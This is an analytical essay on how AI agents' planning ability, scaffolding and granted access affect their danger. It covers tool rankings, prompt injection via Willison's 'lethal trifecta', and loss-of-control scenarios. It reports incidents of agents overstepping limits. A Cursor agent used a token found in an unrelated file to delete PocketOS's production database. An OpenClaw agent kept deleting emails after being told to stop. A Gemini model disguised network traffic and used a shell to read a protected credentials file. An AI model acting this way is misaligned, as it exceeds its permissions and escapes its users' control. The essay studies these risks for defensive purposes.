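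On this view, the scaffold still has to run the loop, but its main remaining contribution is access. An elaborate scaffold and a simple one give roughly the same access if both provide a shell, so the elaborate one's advantage should shrink as models improve.

### What comparisons of scaffolds have found

The older evidence favours the scaffold. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that matching the gain from most of these techniques would have taken more than five times as much computing power in training, and for some more than 20 times. The review also covered fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, so not all of these gains came from scaffolding.

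The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers, tracking both over time on SWE-bench, an older benchmark of software problems. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, and new models in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agents. The gap has recently begun to narrow, but the report cautions that the benchmark may have few hard problems left, or that scaffold builders may not have caught up with the latest models.

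The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores that fit the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. The minimal scaffold here is mini-SWE-agent, which leaves most decisions to the model.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Developer's own scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points |
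| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |

The survey warns that settings such as the number of retries differ between sources, so the trend is only suggestive.

METR ran a more direct test. It measured a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, under different scaffolds. Claude Code and Codex did not significantly outperform METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, although many people had expected them to do much better because their developers had tuned them for particular models. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct 50.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe 14.5 per cent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code (a token is a short piece of text) barely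 changed the result. METR notes that people mostly use the commercial scaffolds interactively, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering further help.

The largest of these tests is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Dan and colleagues ran three models with downloadable weights on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold offered only a shell and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across the scaffolds, Kimi K3's by 1.7, and that of Inkling, the weakest of the three, by 7.5. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7 per cent, and the task 32 per cent.

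The model's share is small partly because all three models were good, and most scores were so high that neither the model nor the scaffold could change them much. More importantly, every scaffold in the test provided a loop and a shell. A model without either would have solved nothing, because it couldn't have edited a file. The 0.3 per cent therefore measures only the difference between working scaffolds, not the effect of having one.

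*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests a pattern that would explain this. A system can't work at all below some minimum of scaffolding. Adding a few basic parts, such as a shell and a way to read and write files, then brings large gains. After that, more scaffolding mainly improves safety and ease of use. The study offers this pattern as an intuition and hasn't measured it, but it matches the results so far.

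Systems can even perform worse with an elaborate scaffold than with a simple one. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested scaffolds on research tasks and found that, with Claude Opus 4.7, the minimal mini-SWE-agent outscored two feature-rich scaffolds, Claude Code and Hermes Agent. With a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, all the scaffolds scored between 56.1 and 58.1 per cent. Switching to Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points with mini-SWE-agent but only 6.1 with Claude Code.

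Scaffolds still greatly affect cost. Vats and Golev found that success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, mostly within the range of chance for 50 tasks. The number of tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold, though some of that may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. A cheaper scaffold lets an operator run more copies or longer attempts for the same money, though it doesn't make the system a better planner.

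### Where the scaffold still makes a large difference

Other recent comparisons found much bigger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the problems in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34 per cent in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46 per cent and 12 per cent respectively.

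Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found something similar when they asked systems to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94.9 per cent of 39 tasks in the Codex scaffold but only 51.3 per cent in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Their logs help explain the gap. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 often tried to read answers off an image of a figure, which it almost never did in Codex. Systems in CORE-Agent were also more likely to abandon a paper's broken code and write their own, which worked less often than repairing the original. Yet CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved all 39 tasks in it. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

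These results show that scaffolds still matter, but not that elaborate scaffolds supply the planning. Codex, where GPT-5.4 did well, is close to a bare loop. The gap seems more likely to come from a badly matched scaffold, which can prevent a model that plans well from using its abilities.

*ReCreate* (2026) argues that scaffolds also determine *which* problems a model can solve. Across five scaffolds, one model solved 184 software issues in total, but it solved only 147 in the best single scaffold and only 52 in every scaffold. Part of this spread is probably chance, because the same model in the same scaffold can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In the analysis by Dan and colleagues, such differences between attempts accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. Five attempts in a single scaffold would also have solved more issues in total than any one of them.

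The most serious counter-evidence comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models on questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in a ReAct loop and 84 per cent in a scaffold that gave the model separate planning, acting and rating roles. That 28-point gap was the largest in the study, and Opus 4.7 was the most capable Anthropic model tested. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, and concluded that the prediction was wrong.

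The figure excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault. Counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools, so tool access may explain part of the difference. In a cleaner comparison between two planning scaffolds with identical tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75 per cent in one and 86 per cent in the other, which is still a sizeable effect. But Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. Current models do much of their planning in that mode, so a planning scaffold has more to add when it is off. The experiment shows that scaffolds can replace some of a model's own planning, but it doesn't show whether models need them to.

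AISI's tests of hacking skill are further evidence that scaffolds matter. Two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model raised the model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed about 13 per cent as many tokens to reach a 25 per cent success rate. The engineers had changed the instructions, the structure of the agent and its tools, so the gain combines added competence with added access. A test with an ordinary scaffold can therefore understate what a determined user would get from the same model.

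On balance, the evidence supports the opposing view for strong models on coding tasks, where most of the planning now comes from the model and a plain loop with a shell is usually enough to elicit it. The scaffold can still add a good deal of competence, or hinder performance, when the model is weaker, the task is unfamiliar or the model's reasoning mode is off.

### What a deployer can still add or withhold

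Deployers have more control over a system's access than over any other part of its agency, provided that software outside the model enforces the limits. Dan and colleagues blocked all network traffic during their tests except the connection to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for outside code as traffic on that connection, and the block stopped it. A written instruction to stay offline would have worked only if the model obeyed it.

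A deployer can also choose among actions that do the same job. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approves it. If a manager approves deleting the wrong folder, the files are still lost. Giving the system a tool that archives files instead of deleting them would remove that risk, whoever makes the decision.

Supervision is just as adjustable. The same model can wait for approval at every step or report only when it has finished. At the lowest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, it leaves long-term planning to its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) concludes that an assessment of an agent's capabilities should inform how much autonomy it gets, but shouldn't determine it.

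Planning ability is much easier to add than to take away. A deployer can improve a weak model with a good procedure, but removing the planning aids from a strong model may barely weaken it. The remaining ways to limit planning are to use a weaker model, turn off reasoning, or fix the steps in advance. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found that detailed scaffolds with fixed steps can raise performance while reducing autonomy, because the system carries out a method someone else worked out. Fixing the steps only confines the system if its tools are limited to what those steps require, since an agent with an unrestricted shell can still do anything the shell allows.

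Persistence falls somewhere in between. A deployer can cap the number of steps, clear the memory after each task and stop the system from starting itself. But broad access can let the system get around these limits. In the SWE-Bench Pro tests, the 30-second limit on commands didn't stop the systems from doing longer jobs, because they could run them in the background and wait. A system with a shell may also be able to save notes to a file that remains after its memory is cleared, or schedule a program to start after the loop has ended. A deployer who wants to limit how long a system keeps working therefore has to consider what its tools allow, as well as setting time limits.

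## Which actions add most to the danger, and how widely are they granted?

A deployer deciding which actions to grant a system can rank them by how much the expected harm would fall if each were removed and everything else stayed the same. Expected harm here is the sum of possible harms, weighted by their probabilities. This reduction depends on what the action does directly, whether anyone can undo it, how far its effects spread before somebody notices, and what further access it can lead to. Nobody can calculate the reduction exactly for a real system, but the main kinds of access differ enough for a rough comparison.

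### Code execution

A system that can run code can change or delete any file its user account can reach, and start any program on the machine. It can also write programs for jobs that nobody gave it a tool for. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT's access to a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can get that access through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or code with an access token (a string of characters that works as a password for software). Withholding the Drive tool does little to block access if a usable token is stored in a file on the same machine.

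Many effects of running code are reversible. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, so they can restore a file that a system has ruined. But they can't restore it if the system also deletes the backups, and nobody can retrieve a secret once a program has sent it elsewhere. Code also runs quickly, so a faulty clean-up script can go through a million records before anyone reads its first error message.

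### Internet access

An AI system that can read web pages can also send data out, because each page request goes to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain data. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can request a page or load an outside image can pass stolen information to an attacker. Reading web pages also exposes the system to text written by strangers, who may have put instructions in it.

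A system can do far more with a browser that lets it click and type. It can then do most of what a person can do on a website, such as post comments, register for services, rent a server or hire a freelancer. The system's owner can take down a post but can't make people forget it, and can't recall an email that someone has read. Writing to ten thousand people takes little more effort than writing to one. Stein suggests that large numbers of agents could flood government websites or emergency phone lines meant for people, but describes such effects of mass deployment as mostly theoretical so far.

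### Money

A deployer can cap the direct loss from a payment tool in advance by limiting the account balance or the card's spending, which is hard to do for a shell. But a spending limit doesn't cap the harm done with what the money buys. A few euros will rent enough server space to host a fraudulent website, and larger sums can buy computing power or other people's work.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payment method. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a card-based service in which agents never see the card details and customers keep their usual protections in eligible disputes. Cryptocurrency transfers are generally final, and Stein warns that tools for making them can cause immediate, irreversible losses. Requiring the user's fingerprint for each payment limits how quickly an agent can move money, but automatic transfers have no such limit. If many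 financial agents withdrew deposits at once, they could cause what Stein calls an "agent bank run".

### Physical machines

A driverless car can kill someone in a second, and nobody can undo that. A two-tonne car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has about 190 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as if it had fallen ten metres. The driving software controls little besides the steering, brakes and accelerator. It can't open a bank account or buy a second car, so its actions gain it almost no further access. Each car endangers only the people in it or near it, but harm can still add up across a fleet, because cars running the same software can make the same mistake.

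General models connected to machines have nearly the opposite profile. A laboratory robot arm may be slow and weak, but a model can direct it to do many different things, and the danger depends on what is within its reach. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, found a group of tool calls for moving reactive chemicals in laboratories, including metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated these calls at 4.8 for risk, among the highest averages in the study, but only 2.9 for autonomy, so the agents seem mostly to have followed explicit instructions. Anthropic couldn't tell which actions in its data were real and which were simulated.

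A general model that also has a browser and a payment card could order chemicals as well as handle them, which a car's driving software could never do. Physical work limits the pace, since one arm can run only so many experiments in a day. That limit doesn't apply to a product that spreads by itself, such as a virus. Physical access of this kind still seems uncommon. Stein found that established companies offered relatively few high-stakes tools outside finance, though these included drone navigation.

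### Accounts, permissions and other agents

Some actions, such as creating an account, do little damage themselves but change what the system can do next. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscribers personal agents, called Dots, that carry out errands. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a Dot can now sign in to websites through a password manager, so one connection may give it access to dozens of accounts. Dots will also soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Many websites let people register with little more than a working email address.

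The power to change permissions is more serious because it undermines the limits on everything else. If the office assistant with a 500-euro card can edit the card's settings, the limit no longer protects the company. Tools that grant this power are already in use. Stein found that the most downloaded package among globally used tools for high-stakes actions can manage permissions in Google Workspace, Google's office software, and send email.

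An agent multiplies what it can do by starting other agents. If it starts two, and each new agent starts two more, the tenth round adds 1,024. Stopping the original doesn't necessarily stop the rest. Operators can close an account, withdraw a permission or shut down an agent in seconds, but only if they know it exists.

### Why a count of tools misleads

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), Khoo, Foo and Lee argue for assessing systems by what they can do, such as execute code, make transactions or delegate to other agents, rather than tool by tool. Several tools may do the same job, as competing web search services do, while one connection to GitHub lets a system both read proposed changes and submit code. An assistant with only a shell may be able to do more than one with four search tools, which add hardly anything to what a single search tool allows.

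The list still needs weights, because a count treats every action equally. An action should get more weight if people can't reverse it, if it affects many people or records at once, or if it makes further actions possible. For example, an office assistant might have one tool that books meeting rooms, one that emails every customer and one that appoints administrators. Anyone can cancel a booking, but nobody can unsend the email, and a new administrator may be able to do almost anything on the network.

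How much an action adds to the danger depends partly on the system's planning ability. Even a weak planner can delete a database by accident, but using one kind of access to gain another takes some skill. So as planning improves, actions that lead to more access should count for more relative to actions that cause damage directly.

How much an action adds to the danger also depends on the system's other tools. In a demonstration that Willison described in November 2025, two file tools in Antigravity, Google's coding product, could not open a protected credentials file. The Gemini model then opened it with a shell command. Removing the two file tools would have made no difference, because the shell could also open files. When tools can replace one another, a deployer may have to remove several before the expected harm falls at all.

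### When the combination is the danger

In other cases, the harm requires several tools together, so removing any one of them prevents it. One example is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of communicating with the outside world. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they are reading, so an attacker can plant commands for them in a web page or document, a technique known as *prompt injection*. Willison imagines an email that tells someone's assistant to forward password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them.

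An attacker can use the system to steal data only if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content where the attacker can plant instructions, and can communicate outward. Even without outward communication, planted instructions might still make the system give bad answers or damage files. An email account can supply all three conditions, though it counts as only one tool.

The attacker does the planning in such a theft, so the system needs only enough ability to follow instructions. This supports the view that access matters more. But a better model might recognise planted instructions and ignore them. Willison reports a July 2026 test of coding agents, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. None of the 720 attempts, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models running in *auto mode*, where software screens the system's actions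 so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

That is a strong result, but it doesn't make the combination safe. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4 per cent of attacks could still work, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Real attackers also search for the cases that work. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still advises removing one of the three ingredients, usually outward communication. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests. Its limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement, so attackers can't use planted text to remove them.

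### What developers have made available

Stein measured how access is changing by collecting 177,436 publicly available tools built between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting models to tools, and came from 19,388 *servers*, small programs that each offer one or more tools. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the model). Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81 per cent of the labels they checked. Stein used downloads, available for 3,854 servers, as a proxy for use.

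| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
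| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The shift towards action is a better guide to the reach of a typical agent than the 36-fold growth in tools, which is misleading for the same reasons as any other count. The shift is especially informative because browser and computer-control tools drove it. These general-purpose tools made up only 14 per cent of tools but 45 per cent of downloads over the whole period. They are also harder to govern than narrow tools. A tool that only sends cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, but a browser can download either a file the user needs or a malicious program.

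Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Finance is the main exception, with far more tools for consequential work than you would expect from its stakes. In medicine, Stein found tools for processing images but not for authorising prescriptions.

Downloads are a rough measure of tool use because Stein counts each installation as a use of every tool on the server, whether or not an agent ever calls it. The data also overrepresent developers who are experimenting and omit companies' private tools. They show a large change in what people are installing, but not how often agents take high-stakes actions.

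### How much freedom agents have in use

Anthropic's study examined a sample of 998,481 actual tool calls by customers' agents. Of these, 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentage doesn't show whether they were routine customer emails or something worse. Claude classified each call from the text around it, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

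Tasks that demanded more planning also tended to get less human supervision. People appeared to play some part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, new users let the system run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. A turn is the work the system does between receiving a user's request and stopping. Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many had moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October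 2025 and January 2026.

That growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that existing models could already work more independently than people let them. If so, users can let a system do more well after its planning ability has improved, or without any improvement.

Requiring a person to approve each action may give less protection than it appears to. Willison reports an experiment for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and were asked, partway through, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands, and Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but it fits the familiar problem of people clicking "OK" out of habit. The result also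 means that a figure such as 73 per cent human involvement is a poor guide to how many bad actions people would stop.

Code execution is spreading along with this freedom. A later analysis by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Companies are also loosening their rules. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a live production system without anyone checking its work.

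### Consumer agents that buy and send

Members of the public can now grant similar access by paying for a subscription. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its 100-dollar monthly plan to the 20-dollar one. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* states that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so business customers may not have to choose to turn them on.

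Meta launched a rival, Muse, in September. It can use other apps to send emails and make payments, as Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026) reports. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number who let it send emails or make payments may be lower, since someone can open an account without connecting a mailbox or a bank card.

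Meta and OpenAI both place checks on their agents' most consequential actions. According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, Muse proposes a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, while a separate agent, Sentinel, watches for actions the user hasn't approved. For purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, users in the United States review the items and the total, then approve the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. These checks are much stricter than those on many coding agents, but they may not last. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI eventually wants the agents to have more control over purchases.

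## Can a system that plans poorly do great harm if it has enough access?

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The program followed fixed rules and did no planning, so a system can evidently do great financial harm without being able to plan.

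### How Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the loss. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an order router called SMARS. The router received customers' orders from other software at Knight, split them into smaller orders, and sent those to the exchanges.

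The router contained an old function called Power Peg. While Knight used it, Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code, and nobody checked whether Power Peg would still stop.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody reviewed the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were complete. On average, each of the 212 customer orders led to almost 19,000 trades.

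The same mistake in a program with less access might have cost Knight very little. But the router could trade with the firm's money, it made nearly 1,500 trades a second, and no software capped the total. The account that received the trades had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about 6.65 billion dollars, including both shares Knight had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

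Knight's staff could plan, unlike the router, but that didn't help much. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, it advised brokers to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The answers depend much more on what the component is connected to than on how well it plans.

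Still, a working counter would have prevented the loss, as would a working limit, and a counter requires only a little competence. Knight's access was also unusual, since the router handled about 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. The case shows that a system can do great harm without planning, but it doesn't show how much difference better planning usually makes.

### The PocketOS deletion

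AI agents have had accidents with some of the same features. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. Jer Crane, the company's founder, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the job. Its single request to Railway deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume within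 nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) calls it a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway both describe it as a Railway token. Crane complains that all Railway tokens carry full authority. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make this option obvious.

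A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete the production data.

The agent's instructions also forbade guessing, as well as running destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, but the purpose of the rule was clear enough. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is plausible, but a model's explanation after the event is not a reliable record of why it acted.

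If the explanation is right, the agent failed at one part of planning, which is predicting results. It was competent in other ways, since it met an obstacle, looked for a way round it, found a credential and wrote a working request. A less capable agent might have stopped at the mismatch and reported it. The agent's own ability helped it get the access, so PocketOS is not a simple case of a poor planner with broad access.

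The most important failure was probably that Railway did not delay deletions requested by programs. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program's request took effect immediately. With the same delay, the agent's bad guess would have done little harm. Railway has since added the delay to programs' requests.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had contacted Crane.

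### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a similar experience in February 2026 with an agent called OpenClaw. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful when it has access to everything, including email, calendars, files and other programs.

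In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue says she told the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that the scaffold had to shorten the accumulated text, a step called *compaction*. According to Yue, her instruction disappeared in the process.

The agent started deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it continued. One of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

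Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to go from the test inbox to the real one. The more basic problem was that her restriction existed only as text. The agent had technical permission to delete emails the whole time, including when it was behaving well on the test inbox. It lacked authorization, but once the instruction was gone, nothing in the software prevented it from deleting them.

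It's hard to call this poor planning, because searching the inbox, keeping a list of exceptions and repeating until the old messages are gone is a sensible way to clear it. A better planner might have cleared it faster. A more cautious model might have checked before deleting anything, but no model can follow an instruction that it no longer receives. It is also unclear whether the model received the messages telling it to stop while it was still working.

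Similar accidents still happen. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of a TV show.

### When a person supplies the planning

All these cases were accidents, but a system that plans poorly may also be dangerous if someone who wants to do harm supplies the planning it lacks.

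Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make their own plans and understand what they would gain from power. Suppose instead that an intelligence agency has a system that is extremely good at breaking into networks and manipulating people, but has no aims of its own. Officers choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and direct each stage. They might gain lasting control over everyone else, which would be as catastrophic as a system taking that control for itself. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a smaller example. It had no agency, but the people behind it spent years planning the attack.

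If this is right, disaster could come earlier than Carlsmith's argument suggests, because advanced capability might arrive before systems that plan for themselves.

One objection is that the officers and the system together form a single planning system with all the properties Carlsmith describes, so the example still requires planning, even if the officers do it. A defender of the argument can reply that it matters who does the planning. Governments can use laws, policing and access controls against people, whereas making an autonomous system safe is largely a technical problem. People who direct a system also leave traces, such as messages and movements of money, and each person can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

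These are good reasons to treat misuse and autonomous AI as separate policy problems, but they don't answer the objection, because somebody still has to plan. The limit on human attention even supports the opposing view, since a system that plans for itself removes that limit. The imagined system also isn't a very poor planner, because breaking into a defended network takes many steps that depend on one another.

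In one recent attack, AI did much of the planning for a person who lacked the skill. Krebs on Security recounts the case, which Amazon's cloud division described in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical ability used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. At one point, the attacker gave a service the layout of a victim's network and working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get further in. The attacker supplied the aim and much of the access, and usually moved on to an easier target when defences were stronger.

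An accident can do great harm without a planner, as Knight's did, but a campaign against people who are defending themselves seems to need one, whether human or machine.

### The size of a failure and how long it lasts

Stix and colleagues propose two scales that help separate these kinds of harm. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it means both stopping the system from doing more damage and stopping any harmful process it has already started. They compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones up again.

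They use the two scales to distinguish three degrees:

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is fairly easy to contain | A coding agent deletes a company's database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm | Human extinction |

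Stix and colleagues set the boundary between the first and second degrees at about 1.4 billion dollars of economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least 1 billion dollars, and adjusted it for inflation. Only the second and third degrees count as loss of control in their scheme.

PocketOS and Yue's inbox clearly belong in the first category. Knight does too if measured by money alone, because its loss is less than half the threshold even after a similar adjustment. But the boundary is debatable, because the same government assessment set a threshold of only 100 million dollars for floods and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and Knight lost well over that.

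One hypothesis based on the two scales is that a system's access determines how much harm a single failure can do, while its planning ability determines whether the harm continues when people try to stop it.

The first half fits the cases well if "size" means the largest possible loss. Power Peg could lose no more than Knight's money and credit allowed, and the agent at PocketOS could delete only what the token gave it access to. The actual loss also depends on factors such as how well the system predicts results and how quickly people notice the problem.

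The second half is too strong. Power Peg kept trading for 45 minutes while Knight's staff tried to stop it. It had no means of resisting them, but they didn't understand what was happening. Yue's agent kept going because she couldn't control it from her phone. Some harmful processes also continue after the system that started them has stopped. If an automated laboratory released a contagious virus by mistake, switching off the laboratory wouldn't end the outbreak.

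A system that plans well can also respond when people intervene. If Knight had disconnected its router from the exchanges, Power Peg couldn't have opened an account with another broker. A capable planner with a reason to continue might try that. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, severely slowing hospitals and ports before people regain control. A program like Power Peg could cause the initial breakdown, but it couldn't counter each attempt to repair it.

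Stix and colleagues' data can't test this hypothesis. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 of these, eight bounded and four strict, were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate for both severity and persistence, since the scenarios seldom gave enough detail to measure the two separately. Each scenario therefore gets the same score on both scales, and none can appear as a huge but brief failure or as a small one that is hard to stop. They acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect measure and invite others to find a better one.

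### Weapons and critical infrastructure

Some single failures would be so severe that it would hardly matter whether the system did anything afterwards. For example, a program that launches missiles whenever a sensor reports an attack needs no model of the world and no objective beyond that rule. A false reading could start a war, and the program's part would be over within minutes. The harm would continue because leaders on the other side would retaliate, and people on both sides would plan the attacks that followed.

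Access matters most when a system plans poorly. Stix and colleagues count the military and critical national infrastructure among high-stakes settings. They also argue that solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right objectives, wouldn't remove the danger, because once systems have enough access, a "pure malfunction", a fault that doesn't come from a bad objective, could also cause a loss of control.

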